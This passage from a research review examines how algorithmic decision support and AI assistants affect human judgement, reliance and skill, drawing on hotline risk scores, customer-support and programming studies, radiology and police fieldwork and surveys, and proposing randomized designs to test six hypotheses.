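| Score of 11 to 15, in other cases | About 30% |
| Flag, all cases | 66% |
| Flag that should not have been there | 57% |

If the staff had simply followed the screen, the first two rows would match, and so would the last two. The staff responded especially well to scores that were too low. They investigated reports that deserved a flag about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. These investigations also tended to be worthwhile. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

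The staff may not have noticed the fault. They still had the call and the family's records, and may have decided from those without wondering why the score was low. Either way, this is evidence against a strong form of H2, the prediction that people with a system consider less evidence. But the hotline staff already had other information about the case, whereas a fraud investigator who receives a summary without the login records has to go and find them.

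De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool showed a number without the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have revealed the zeros. But staff might also have decided that the list saved them from opening the original records, and then they would have repeated the mistake.

Scores that were too high did more damage. In a reanalysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in cases where staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the score. The approval rule may explain this more than trust in the score does, since staff had to defend their doubts to a supervisor but could order an investigation without doing so.

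The fault wasn't random, so two other explanations remain possible. The recalculated scores used information as it stood later, including who the county thought had harmed the child. An investigation may have turned up facts that raised a family's recalculated score, making it look as if staff had spotted an underestimate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros. Staff may also have rejected some high scores because of what the tool measured. It predicted both removal from home and further reports to the hotline, and displayed the higher of the two scores. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped the prediction of further reports because a high score didn't necessarily point to serious abuse or neglect.

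The staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. The data end in December 2017, so they can't show whether the later hires did as well.

### Scores that changed what teams discussed

Later trials measured what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized access to a similar score for 4,681 reports in one American county. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and could look up the score for a random subset of families. They looked it up in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

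Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. If the researchers had judged the tool by how often people agreed with it, they would have thought it had failed.

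Grimon and Mills analysed the notes teams wrote during their discussions to find out what had changed. In their notes, teams with the score seemed to give more weight to things it left out, such as who lived in the household and whether the family's circumstances had changed. The improvement was concentrated in complicated reports, including those where the team had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could think harder about the new allegation.

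This is unusually direct support for the designers' old assumption that relief from routine work frees attention for harder work, and it is evidence against H2. But teams could have considered facts that they didn't record in the notes. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills estimated that injury admissions fell by 29%.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, unlike the average human-AI combination in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. They had to calculate this rather than observe it because, for legal and practical reasons, the score alone didn't decide what happened to any group of families. The estimate is still plausible, because the caller's account gave the teams information that the tool didn't have.

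In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo describe a trial covering 4,752 maltreatment reports in Northampton County. Supervisors who received the risk score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of this fall could be automatic, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report. Even so, both trials found signs of benefit, although people in the other trial didn't investigate high-scoring children more often.

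### Support agents when the tool went down

The customer-support study that Tsipursky describes is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). The firm introduced its assistant to different agents at different times, so agents still waiting for it could serve as a comparison. Productivity rose by 15% on average, but the effect varied widely between agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

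The theory of technology dominance predicts nearly the opposite, that experts can use a tool safely while novices are harmed by it. The kind of help may explain the difference, since a novice can learn from how customers react to the suggested replies, while an expert may already have a better reply in mind.

Those figures all cover work done with the assistant on. The outages are better evidence about learning because technical problems removed the suggestions without warning, so neither agents nor managers chose when to work without them. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. This is evidence for H4, the prediction that support raises unaided performance.

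An agent who works faster during an outage than she did before getting the assistant may have learned from it, but she might have improved anyway. In an invented example, an agent takes 40 minutes per chat before she gets the assistant, 33 minutes with it, and 36 minutes during an outage three months later. She seems to have kept four of the seven minutes she gained. But if agents still waiting for the assistant went from 40 to 37 minutes over the same period, the assistant accounts for only one of those four minutes. The chats that arrive during an outage may also differ from the usual ones, and speed doesn't show whether she solved the customer's problem.

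Outages are also short. An outage can show that an agent has learned good phrases, but it may end before she meets the rare problems she has stopped practising. *Generative AI at Work* also reports that agents' English improved, particularly outside the United States. This is weaker evidence of learning than the outages, because the assistant may have written some of the fluent sentences.

Yao cites a study of hospital emergency departments in which adopting a tool that makes recommendations was associated with slower improvement with experience. This supports H3, the prediction that people fail to learn what a system does for them, although hospitals that adopt such tools may differ from the rest. Yao also cites research on taxi drivers, in which route suggestions made less skilled drivers more productive without making them more skilled. A driver can reach passengers sooner by following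 a suggested route without knowing why it is faster, so she learns little about the city.

### Programmers whose practice began to look different

Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users practise on problems that the site marks automatically, and enter contests that give them a chess-style rating. Yao wanted to know whether people who practise with AI improve more slowly. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so he inferred it from three habits: solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and resubmitting less often within half an hour of a failure. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution should show all three. Yao combines them into a score he calls an "AI-prompt signature".

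The signature is a shaky measure of AI use. Practice did shift towards it among people who entered the site's contests after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared. Their share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about 6 percentage points more than that of people who had entered by 2018. But there was no jump when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people who entered between 2019 and Copilot's release looked the same as later entrants at the same stage of their careers. The difference between the post-Copilot entrants and the earliest group was also absent on the easiest problems, where AI should have helped most. Yao acknowledges that a gradual change in how people practise, together with beginners growing more experienced, could explain the shift just as well as AI.

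For the main result, Yao compared how much ratings rose after ChatGPT's release for users who had reached the finals of two contests that ban AI and for users who hadn't. One contest is for university teams and the other for school pupils, and both have several qualifying rounds and supervised finals. The table shows the difference in rating points gained for each one-unit increase in the signature, with standard errors in brackets.

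| First rated contest | Finalists | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −2.7 (5.8) | −3.8 (3.5) |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −0.2 (5.1) | −10.7 (3.1) |
| June 2021–2024 | +13.7 (17.4) | −23.1 (5.9) |

Among users who never reached a final, a one-standard-deviation difference in the signature was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain was about 300 points, so the slowdown was modest. It means slower growth relative to other users, not a loss of existing skill. Yao found no clear relationship among finalists.

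In the finals for university teams, among people who had started after Copilot, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were in teams that solved slightly more problems. A typical difference in that shift went with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 per team. Only 67 people from this group took part, and each shared a score with two teammates. The trend within the group just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), but it differed significantly from the trend among the oldest group (p = 0.028).

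### Why the finalists complicate the result

Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice, while others practise with it by asking for hints or checking their work. The two uses look alike in the records, but the qualifying rounds exclude the people who let AI replace practice, because they can't solve the problems alone. Among those who remain, the signature marks a helpful way of using AI.

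This may be right, but the same filter could hide harm. Suppose that AI lowers its users' skill by 10 points, and that a contest admits only people with a skill of 70 or more. AI users then qualify only if their skill would have been at least 80 without it. If skill without AI is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, qualifiers who don't use AI average 85 points and qualifiers who do average 80. The gap in the contest records is only 5 points, because the weaker AI users didn't qualify.

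The example could explain why a loss looks smaller among finalists, but it doesn't by itself explain why a shift towards the signature went with better results in the finals. Coaching could explain that, because finalists often train in university programmes with teammates and selected problems, and good training might change both how people practise and how they perform. Also, many of the finalists had qualified before these AI tools existed, so the rounds couldn't have filtered them by how they used AI. Yao expected the contrast between finalists and others to be missing among the earliest entrants, and it was.

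Dropout is another problem. Yao included only people who kept practising after ChatGPT's release, which excluded 43% of the finalists and about 34% of the others. When he relaxed this requirement as far as he could, a stronger signature was associated with significantly smaller gains among finalists too, so he calls the contrast between finalists and others suggestive.

Another result makes it less likely that AI caused the slow growth. Outside the finals, people whose own practice moved furthest towards the signature didn't gain less than others. If a change of habit were holding people back, those who had changed most should have fallen behind. The signature may instead mark a type of user. For example, people who mostly practise on problems they find easy would solve more at the first attempt and might also improve more slowly. But Codeforces contests are unsupervised, and the site's ban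 on AI, in place since September 2024, can't be enforced in practice. Heavy users of AI may have ratings that overstate what they can do alone, which would hide some of the harm.

An experiment that Yao cites better supports the idea that the same tool helps some learners and holds others back. Patent lawyers worked with AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers outperformed those who had never had it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly. Yao also describes more encouraging research on chess, in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find every move.

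### Whether users of one system become more alike

After the Allegheny score was introduced, the staff's decisions matched it more closely. H6 is a different claim, that users of one system come to match each other. One can happen without the other. Suppose two judges each require bail from 30% of low-risk defendants, and both then receive a formula that recommends releasing them. If one judge follows it and drops to 10% while the other ignores it, their decisions overall match the formula better than before, but the judges now differ by 20 percentage points.

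Something like this seems to have happened in Kentucky. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2019 study of bail there, in which judges followed the recommendations more often in counties with more white residents. Judges also overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black. The gap in detention between black and white defendants grew, even though the judges used the same kind of risk assessment. Convergence therefore depends on how evenly people follow a system as well as on how many people have it.

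The hotline records provide more evidence about shared errors. One faulty database supplied everyone's scores, so staff who relied on them alone would have repeatedly overlooked the same kind of family. They mostly avoided this because each of them could check the call and the records. Mistaken flags had more influence, perhaps because all staff faced the same approval rule. An organisation's procedures can apparently make its employees' errors more alike, even when the employees doubt the score.

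Customer support is the clearest case of people growing more alike, since the newer agents began to communicate more like the best ones. This was probably an improvement for customers. The small fall in quality among the best agents is more worrying. If they had started sending suggested replies in place of better ones of their own, they too would have become more like their colleagues, and the firm would have fewer good examples for anybody to learn from, including the next version of the assistant.

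## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys

Court and hotline records show what people decided, but rarely what they looked at first or who in the office did the thinking. To learn this, some researchers spend months in a workplace, watching people do their jobs and asking them questions as they work. Surveys reach far more people, but depend on what respondents can report about themselves.

### Three radiology departments

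Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Their fieldwork began in January 2019 and included more than 500 hours of observation over ten months, covering over 1,000 cases. The radiologists taught students while they worked, so they often explained their reasoning aloud.

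Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments, each of which had an AI tool with good published results. None of the tools included reasons with its output. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the output, and in all three departments the two differed in most of the observed cases.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool showed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | A child's bone age in years and months |
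| Main evidence for checking it | A scan in many thin slices, and earlier scans | Eight mammogram images, earlier ones and health records | One x-ray of the hand and a textbook |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the marked area closely and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the mark | Looked at the same x-ray again and kept the first answer |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each circle, changed the contrast and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, while a nodule ends abruptly, so they could often work out for themselves whether the tool was right. One radiologist found three marks in places he hadn't flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

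Lebovitz and colleagues call this engaged augmentation. The tool gave no reasons for its results, so engaging with them meant looking for reasons in the scan. In the other two departments, the researchers observed unengaged use, in which people accept or ignore a result without relating it to their own view. Radiologists there mostly ignored the results, and one breast radiologist said, "I blow so many things off."

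Only one department engaged with its tool. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that engagement depends on whether the tool reduces doubt, how much time people have, and how much other evidence they can consult. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The bone-age radiologists had more time per case but almost nothing to check the tool against. One of them put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, while the tool estimated nearly 10. She tried to find out why the two differed, but could only compare the same x-ray with the same textbook.

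The kind of question the radiologists faced probably mattered too. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and the tool pointed to places where one might be. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether a visible spot was dangerous, and a shape drawn around the spot didn't help with that.

The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss the marks. In the Swedish screening trial, unaided radiologists found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would find about one cancer every two days. If a tool marked something in 30 of those 100 women (an invented figure), nearly all of its marks would be false alarms, and examining each one thoroughly would leave the radiologist less time for everything else.

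Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term data on patients' health, so they couldn't tell whether the radiologists or the tools were right. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of a spot that the tool hadn't marked, and another doctor later judged the spot benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a visit, but the second doctor's judgement was also just an opinion. The study therefore shows how people used the tools, but gives no evidence that engaged use led to better diagnoses.

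Lebovitz and colleagues also argue that unengaged use is essentially automation. This makes sense for people who accept whatever the tool shows, but not for radiologists who ignore it. These radiologists still make their decisions themselves, as they did before the hospital bought the tool, although it now takes up their time.

The rule that radiologists form their own view first resembles the steps that designers use in experiments to reduce overreliance. In two of the three departments, the rule meant that the tool hardly influenced anyone. The study can't show what would have happened if the marks had been on the screen from the start, where H1, the anchoring hypothesis, predicts the strongest effect. The tool led the lung radiologists to take a second look at the evidence, which goes against H2's prediction that people with a system consider less of it.

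Effort alone doesn't explain the radiologists' success. In di Prisco and Dello Russo's puzzle experiments, most of the students who accepted a suggestion they didn't understand had also tried hard to explain it. But the radiologists had a scan that could prove the suggestion wrong, and the students had no such evidence.

### Police staff who replaced the predictions

The radiologists used their tools themselves, but in many organisations somebody else reads the output and passes it on. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, followed a group who did this in the Dutch police for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed their work for 565 hours, conducted 33 formal interviews and eventually did some of the work herself. An article based on the same fieldwork, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, appeared in 2022.

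The police had built a Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divided a map of the country into small squares and predicted a week ahead where and when burglaries and similar crimes were likely. Police managers, who decided where to send patrols, didn't want to work with the map. They left it to intelligence officers, who had until then done low-status work searching databases for colleagues.

At first the intelligence officers just passed the predictions on. Every week they selected 168 time slots from a menu, one by one, and typed the results into a document. They left nothing out, because they assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. But the managers didn't know this, and they found the lists too long to use.

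The officers then tried to find out why the system made its predictions, because the reason affected what the police should do. One explained that if a prediction came from past burglaries in the area, he could suggest more patrols, but if it came from the residents' wealth, the police should warn them to improve their locks. The data scientists, who considered the calculation too complex for human reasoning, gave the officers a list of the variables but didn't show which ones mattered for a given prediction.

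This is a little surprising, because CAS used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. In its basic form, it adds up a weighted list of facts:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a crime in a square, each x is one of 47 facts about the square, such as the time since the last burglary, and each b is a weight the model learned from past records. For any square, a programmer could compare each fact with its national average, multiply the difference by the weight and list the three largest results. One officer told Waardenburg that even a top three would help. Officers might have used the list to decide whether to recommend patrols or locks, though it wouldn't have shown what caused the burglaries and could mislead when several facts overlap. The predictions were probably harder to understand than necessary, partly because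 the data scientists worked in another building and rarely met their users.

The officers turned to sources they could examine, reading police reports and asking patrol officers about the streets in question. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots to 5 and from 56 locations to 2, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. This filtering made the advice more believable, but it may have removed the predictions that would have told the managers something new.

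The intelligence officers also added details to the predictions, including the names of possible suspects. The developers had deliberately kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but a manager told the officers that the predictions would mean more if they "dared to add suspects". Someone who audited only the software would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

By the end, the officers had largely stopped using CAS in favour of a simpler Excel-based tool that sorted past crimes in a way they could follow. They decided what the problem was and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS's predictions matched. The managers received one slide with a short recommendation and usually followed it, though they often looked at their phones during the presentation. Neither the managers nor the data scientists realised that the recommendations were mostly no longer based on the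 predictions.

Burglaries in the area had fallen by 47% in a year, and the station had won a national award. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that burglars may have moved on to other crimes. The intelligence officers had also already heavily edited the advice that managers credited to the software, and would later write it themselves. A researcher who saw only the weekly recommendations and the managers' decisions might have made the same mistake and reported that police managers rely heavily on machine learning.

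### Bankers who trusted their tools

The Dutch officers distrusted what they couldn't explain. *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (Anthony, 2021) examines people who do the opposite and "black box" a tool, trusting it without understanding how it works. Anthony spent two years observing four groups in an investment bank.

In some groups, junior bankers ran the analytical tools and only senior bankers interpreted the results. In the others, juniors and seniors worked on the analysis together.

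To question a figure, people need to know how the tool produced it and what it ought to look like. Having junior bankers run the tool and senior bankers judge its results uses the juniors' less expensive time and the seniors' better judgement, but it splits this knowledge between them. Suppose a valuation tool assumes that a company will grow by 3% a year for ever. The junior banker sees the 3% but doesn't know that the company's main patent is about to expire. The senior banker knows about the patent but sees only the final price. Each may reasonably think the other has checked. If they sit together, one of them will probably ask where the 3% came from.

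*Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (Anthony, 2018) describes why such questions become more important as tools grow more complex and embed assumptions that workers would once have made themselves. For example, a banker who opens a finished valuation tool may never learn that someone chose its growth rate, a choice the banker would have had to make when starting from an empty spreadsheet. H3, the substitution hypothesis, could come true in this way without anybody forgetting anything, because junior bankers would learn to operate the tool but never learn the judgement built into it.

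### Surgical trainees with nothing to do

People can also lose practice without using the new technology. In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2019) compared how trainees learned robotic and traditional surgery, using a two-year study at five sites and interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs someone to assist. The trainee starts with simple tasks and takes over more of the operation as she improves. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control the instruments alone from a console, so the trainee mostly watches. If she takes over, the operation slows down and the senior surgeon can't easily help.

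Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they did it partly by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed with simulators, recordings and whatever else they could find, and sought out operations where nobody supervised them closely. Beane calls this shadow learning. Hospitals could easily overlook how few trainees became competent, because the operations went well and some trainees did learn.

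A surgical robot gives no advice, so this is not a study of decision support. But decision support could have the same effect in the bank's fraud department. If software summarised each case so well that an experienced investigator no longer needed a junior to collect the records, the junior would lose her practice because of a tool given to her senior colleague.

Experiments on learning would miss this because researchers give every participant the same cases. These experiments can show what a person learns from a case with or without help, but not who will get the case. An experienced team's records would also miss it, and might even show an improvement, because they no longer include the people who lost something.

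### How far fieldwork can take the argument

Fieldwork is also well suited to showing how people divide responsibility for a decision, which is absent from an experiment with one participant and one screen. At the American hospital, responsibility stayed with the radiologists because they signed the reports, and one radiologist mentioned this as a reason not to trust the machine too much. In the Dutch police, it spread across three groups. The data scientists expected the intelligence officers to interpret the output, the managers assumed that people who knew CAS had thought the advice through, and the intelligence officers left the decision to the managers. If a patrol had harassed an innocent man because his name was on the slide, each group could have blamed another.

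But each of these studies covers only a few groups, which differ in many ways. The lung and breast radiologists had different tools, patients and workloads, so the comparison can't show whether shorter queues would have made the breast radiologists more engaged. People may also behave more carefully when a researcher is sitting next to them. And a researcher who stays for two years at one bank learns a great deal about that bank but can't tell how many other banks are like it.

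All four studies also predate the spread of language models at work. A chatbot could answer the question that the Dutch officers kept asking, why this street and why now. Lebovitz and colleagues expect explanations to make engagement easier but not to make people willing to spend time on it, and a fluent answer might make the extra time seem unnecessary. A language model could also take over the officers' job of turning predictions into advice, and managers would probably like the result, since they wanted short recommendations. But the officers noticed that CAS was predicting thefts from cars where cars weren't allowed. A language model without the parking rules would describe those predictions as smoothly as the others.

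### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys reach more people and cover newer tools. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) draws on over 900 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many said their thinking had shifted from producing material to checking it and fitting it into their work.

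Other surveys have produced more worrying figures. Baldeo (2026) surveyed 1,923 adults, 58% of whom said the AI "did most of the thinking". In another 2026 survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more did worse on his measures of critical thinking and reported more cognitive offloading.

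Researchers can hardly study some things without asking people, because only the person who did a task knows how hard it felt, how sure she was of the result and whether the finished work seemed like her own. These feelings affect how people act. For example, an analyst who feels that the software wrote her report may be slower to defend it when a client objects, even if she chose every argument in it. If 58% of people say that a machine did most of the thinking, employers should at least ask them which part they did themselves.

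But an employer can't use the figure to determine how much thinking people did, because "most" has no unit. Someone who spends an hour working out what to ask and two minutes reading the reply might answer either way, depending on which part she counts as thinking. People may also choose memorable examples or give the answer that makes them look diligent.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence of lost ability. Workers who have lost a skill may not notice until they need it, much as the Turkish pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those who worry about losing a skill may still have it. Physicians who answered a survey in 2026 could also have read about the Polish colonoscopy study, in which case their fear would partly reflect its finding instead of independently confirming it.

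### The same correlation without any harm

A correlation like Gerlich's could arise because AI use weakens critical thinking, or because people who find critical thinking difficult use AI more.

In this invented example, an employer gives 200 people a reasoning test. The 100 strong reasoners always score 80, and the 100 weaker ones always score 60. AI doesn't affect anyone's ability. But the weaker reasoners find written work harder, so 70 of them use AI heavily, compared with 30 of the strong ones.

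| | Strong reasoners | Weaker reasoners | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| Light users | 70 | 30 | 74 |

Heavy users score 8 points lower, and heavy use has a correlation of −0.4 with the test score. A journalist could report that AI is associated with a clear decline in reasoning, but nobody's reasoning has declined, and every score would stay the same if the employer banned AI.

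Age could have a similar effect. In Gerlich's study, younger people relied more on AI and scored lower on critical thinking. They may also differ from older people in education and experience. A larger survey would measure the correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't help explain it.

Some of the correlation may well still reflect real harm, though the surveys can't show how much. Experiments in which researchers decided who got a chatbot have found that those who got one performed worse afterwards without it.

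### Confidence and the self-reinforcing circle

Lee and colleagues' results fit the half of H5 in which low confidence leads to more reliance, since people with less confidence in themselves reported less critical thinking when they used AI. But the results compare different people at one time, so we can't tell from them whether using AI had gradually lowered these people's confidence or they had always doubted themselves.

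Researchers also need to separate people's confidence in an answer from their confidence that they could have found it themselves. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a chatbot were more confident in their answers than people working alone. This does not necessarily contradict H5, because a person can become more confident in an answer while becoming less confident that she could have found it without help. Only the loss of confidence in her own ability would give her a reason to rely on the system more next time.

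A physician who fears losing a skill might even break the circle by deliberately working without the software, like the plant operators in Bainbridge's anecdote who switched the process to manual at night. The surveys would be more useful if they included a question about how clinicians had responded to this fear.

The fieldwork includes a few cases of the situation that H5 describes. A radiologist assessing bone age kept disagreeing with her tool and wondered whether "it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages." She had become less confident, but she and her colleagues still rarely adopted the tool's answers. A lung radiologist came closer to the dependence that H5 predicts. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, she messaged the technician, telephoned, worked on another case while she waited, and then reluctantly wrote the report without it. She could evidently still do the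 job, but nobody measured whether she did it as well as before.

The Dutch intelligence officers went through the reverse of this cycle. They began with little knowledge of police work and passed on whatever CAS predicted. Because they had to explain predictions that nobody could explain to them, they questioned patrol officers and read reports until they knew the area well. As they grew more confident, they relied less on the system, and the managers who had once sent them to search databases now included them in their meetings.

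## Research designs that could test the hypotheses

Many of the results so far could have other explanations, such as a change in patients in the Polish colonoscopy study. Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by randomly assigning who gets which kind of help, and when they get or lose it. The table gives one such test for each hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | What researchers assign at random | What they measure | Result that would refute it |
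|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Anchoring | Advice, some of it wrong, before or after people study the case | How far answers move towards the wrong advice | On those cases, people answer as they would without advice |
| H2 Narrowing | A recommendation, the evidence alone, or neither | Evidence seen and explanations considered | People given a recommendation see and consider as much as the others |
| H3 Substitution | Access to the system for weeks or months | Unaided performance on the step it takes over | Former users do that step as well as people who kept doing it |
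| H4 Scaffolding | The style of help, or none | Unaided performance weeks later and on new problems | No style of help beats the same time spent without it |
| H5 Self-reinforcement | The price of help, which changes over time | Skill, confidence and requests for help | Cheap help leaves skill and confidence intact, or they fall and requests don't rise |
| H6 Convergence | Groups to one system, several or none | How often two members make the same mistake | Mistakes overlap equally in all groups |

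A finding of "no difference" refutes a hypothesis only if the study could have detected a difference that matters. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists, for example, showed no significant loss, but their results were compatible with a fall of five percentage points. Researchers should state in advance the smallest effect they care about, and claim a refutation only if the confidence interval excludes an effect that large.

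### Advice before or after a person's own view

To test H1, researchers would give everyone the same cases and insert wrong advice in a few of them. One group would see the advice first, another would see it after studying the case, and a third would see none. The usual weight of advice doesn't work here, because people who see the advice first have no initial estimate. Researchers can compute a version for the whole group instead:

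pull of advice = (average answer with advice − average answer without) ÷ (advice − average answer without)

Suppose investigators who see no score put the chance of fraud at 30% on average, and the software wrongly puts it at 80%. If those who see the score last average 40%, they have moved a fifth of the way from 30% to 80%, so the score's pull is 0.2. If those who see it first average 55%, its pull is 0.5. Reasonable trust in the software could explain a pull of 0.2, but not the extra 0.3, which comes only from the order.

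However, people who write down an estimate before they see the advice may stick to it just to be consistent. The difference between the groups would then reflect both the influence of the advice and people's attachment to their own answers. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) avoided this problem by not asking participants to commit to an answer before they had seen all the information. Some saw an anchor (a number that might sway them) before the background information, and others saw it afterwards. Estimates were closer to the anchor when it came first. Their distance from it averaged 0.51 of the distance between the anchor and the true value, compared with 0.68 when it came last. The experiment is a useful model for a test of H1 but only weak evidence for H1, because the anchors weren't advice from a system.

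The inserted errors are the main threat to validity. If a third of the advice is wrong, people soon notice, and the experiment measures how they treat a bad system. Researchers should keep the error rate close to that of the real tool, even though this requires many more cases. Participants must also have access to the evidence against each error, and people without advice must usually find it.

The same method works for written advice. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a trial in which students received writing suggestions from an AI system, including flawed ones such as an incorrect interpretation of results. The researchers randomly assigned some students to justify each decision in writing and others to decide without a written justification. A further 66 students could accept or reject all the suggestions at once, as most commercial tools allow. But a fault kept some of them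 from making informed choices about individual suggestions, so the researchers couldn't analyse which suggestions this group accepted.

### A recommendation or only the evidence

To test H2, researchers could give three groups of investigators the same file, in which one record contradicts the obvious explanation. The software would give one group a recommendation and another the sorted evidence without a recommendation, while the third group would search the raw file. The researchers would log which records each investigator opens and ask the investigators to write down every explanation they consider.

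Counting the records investigators open and asking them to list possible explanations can both give misleading results. The evidence group already has the login records on screen and doesn't need to open them, so a count would make that group look careless. Asking afterwards whether each person knew the decisive fact, regardless of how they learned it, is a better measure. Asking for a list of explanations may also make people think of more. Researchers can check this by asking only a random half of each group for a list and comparing the two halves' final decisions.

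*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial with a similar comparison. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to check ten health claims with an assistant that gave its answer first, with one that gave the evidence first, or by practising with sources. But the groups also differed in whether people committed to a first view, could revise it and received feedback, so the trial can't isolate the effect of seeing the evidence first. The assistant was also always right, so the trial can't test whether evidence helps people catch wrong answers. A stricter trial would change one feature at a time and have the assistant give some wrong answers.

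### Tests after weeks and on new problems

To test H3 and H4, researchers would randomly assign trainees to receive finished answers, hints, comments on their own attempts, or no help, and then take the help away. Scores on an immediate test can reflect tiredness or a temporary reluctance to work alone, as well as lost learning. A delayed test, several weeks later, measures what trainees have retained. A transfer test uses unfamiliar problems to show whether they learned a principle or just particular answers. If trainees had practised on cases in which swindlers pose as bank staff, a transfer test might use a case in which one poses as a landlord.

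Studies with delayed tests have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews a trial with 120 students in which those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally. In another trial, with 211 students, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The difference in delay might explain the conflict, but finding out would require testing the same people at both points.

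The order of assisted and unaided work also matters. At the end of the health-claim session, everyone who had practised with AI judged four more claims with the assistant and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Anyone does better with an assistant that is always right, so these falls don't measure lost skill. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the unaided claims came last. The researchers shuffled the claims, but they should also have had a random half of the participants start without the assistant.

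After a median of eight days, 474 of the 552 participants returned to judge 16 new claims using evidence but no AI answer. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The other 14% of participants didn't return, and dropout like this can bias any delayed test. If weaker learners drop out more often in one group than in the other, that group will seem to have learned more, much as the exclusions in Liu and colleagues' first experiment distorted their comparison. Researchers should follow up everyone they assigned, including people who found the work discouraging, and report how much the missing results could change the conclusion.

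Researchers can assign a style of help but not how people use it. One trainee may click through five hints until the answer is obvious, while another may get a finished answer and check it carefully. Of the trials reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, three randomized the style of help, and none randomized how much of the thinking people did themselves. If a trial finds that hints lead to better unaided scores, that result is enough for a bank choosing between two products, but it doesn't prove that the hints worked by making trainees think more.

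### How many people a study needs

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether computer-aided detection lowers endoscopists' unaided adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, roughly the fall in the Polish study. It plans to compare endoscopists who have used the software with others who haven't. If each procedure were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

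where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Here n = 7.84 × 0.3732 ÷ 0.0036, or about 810 procedures in each group.

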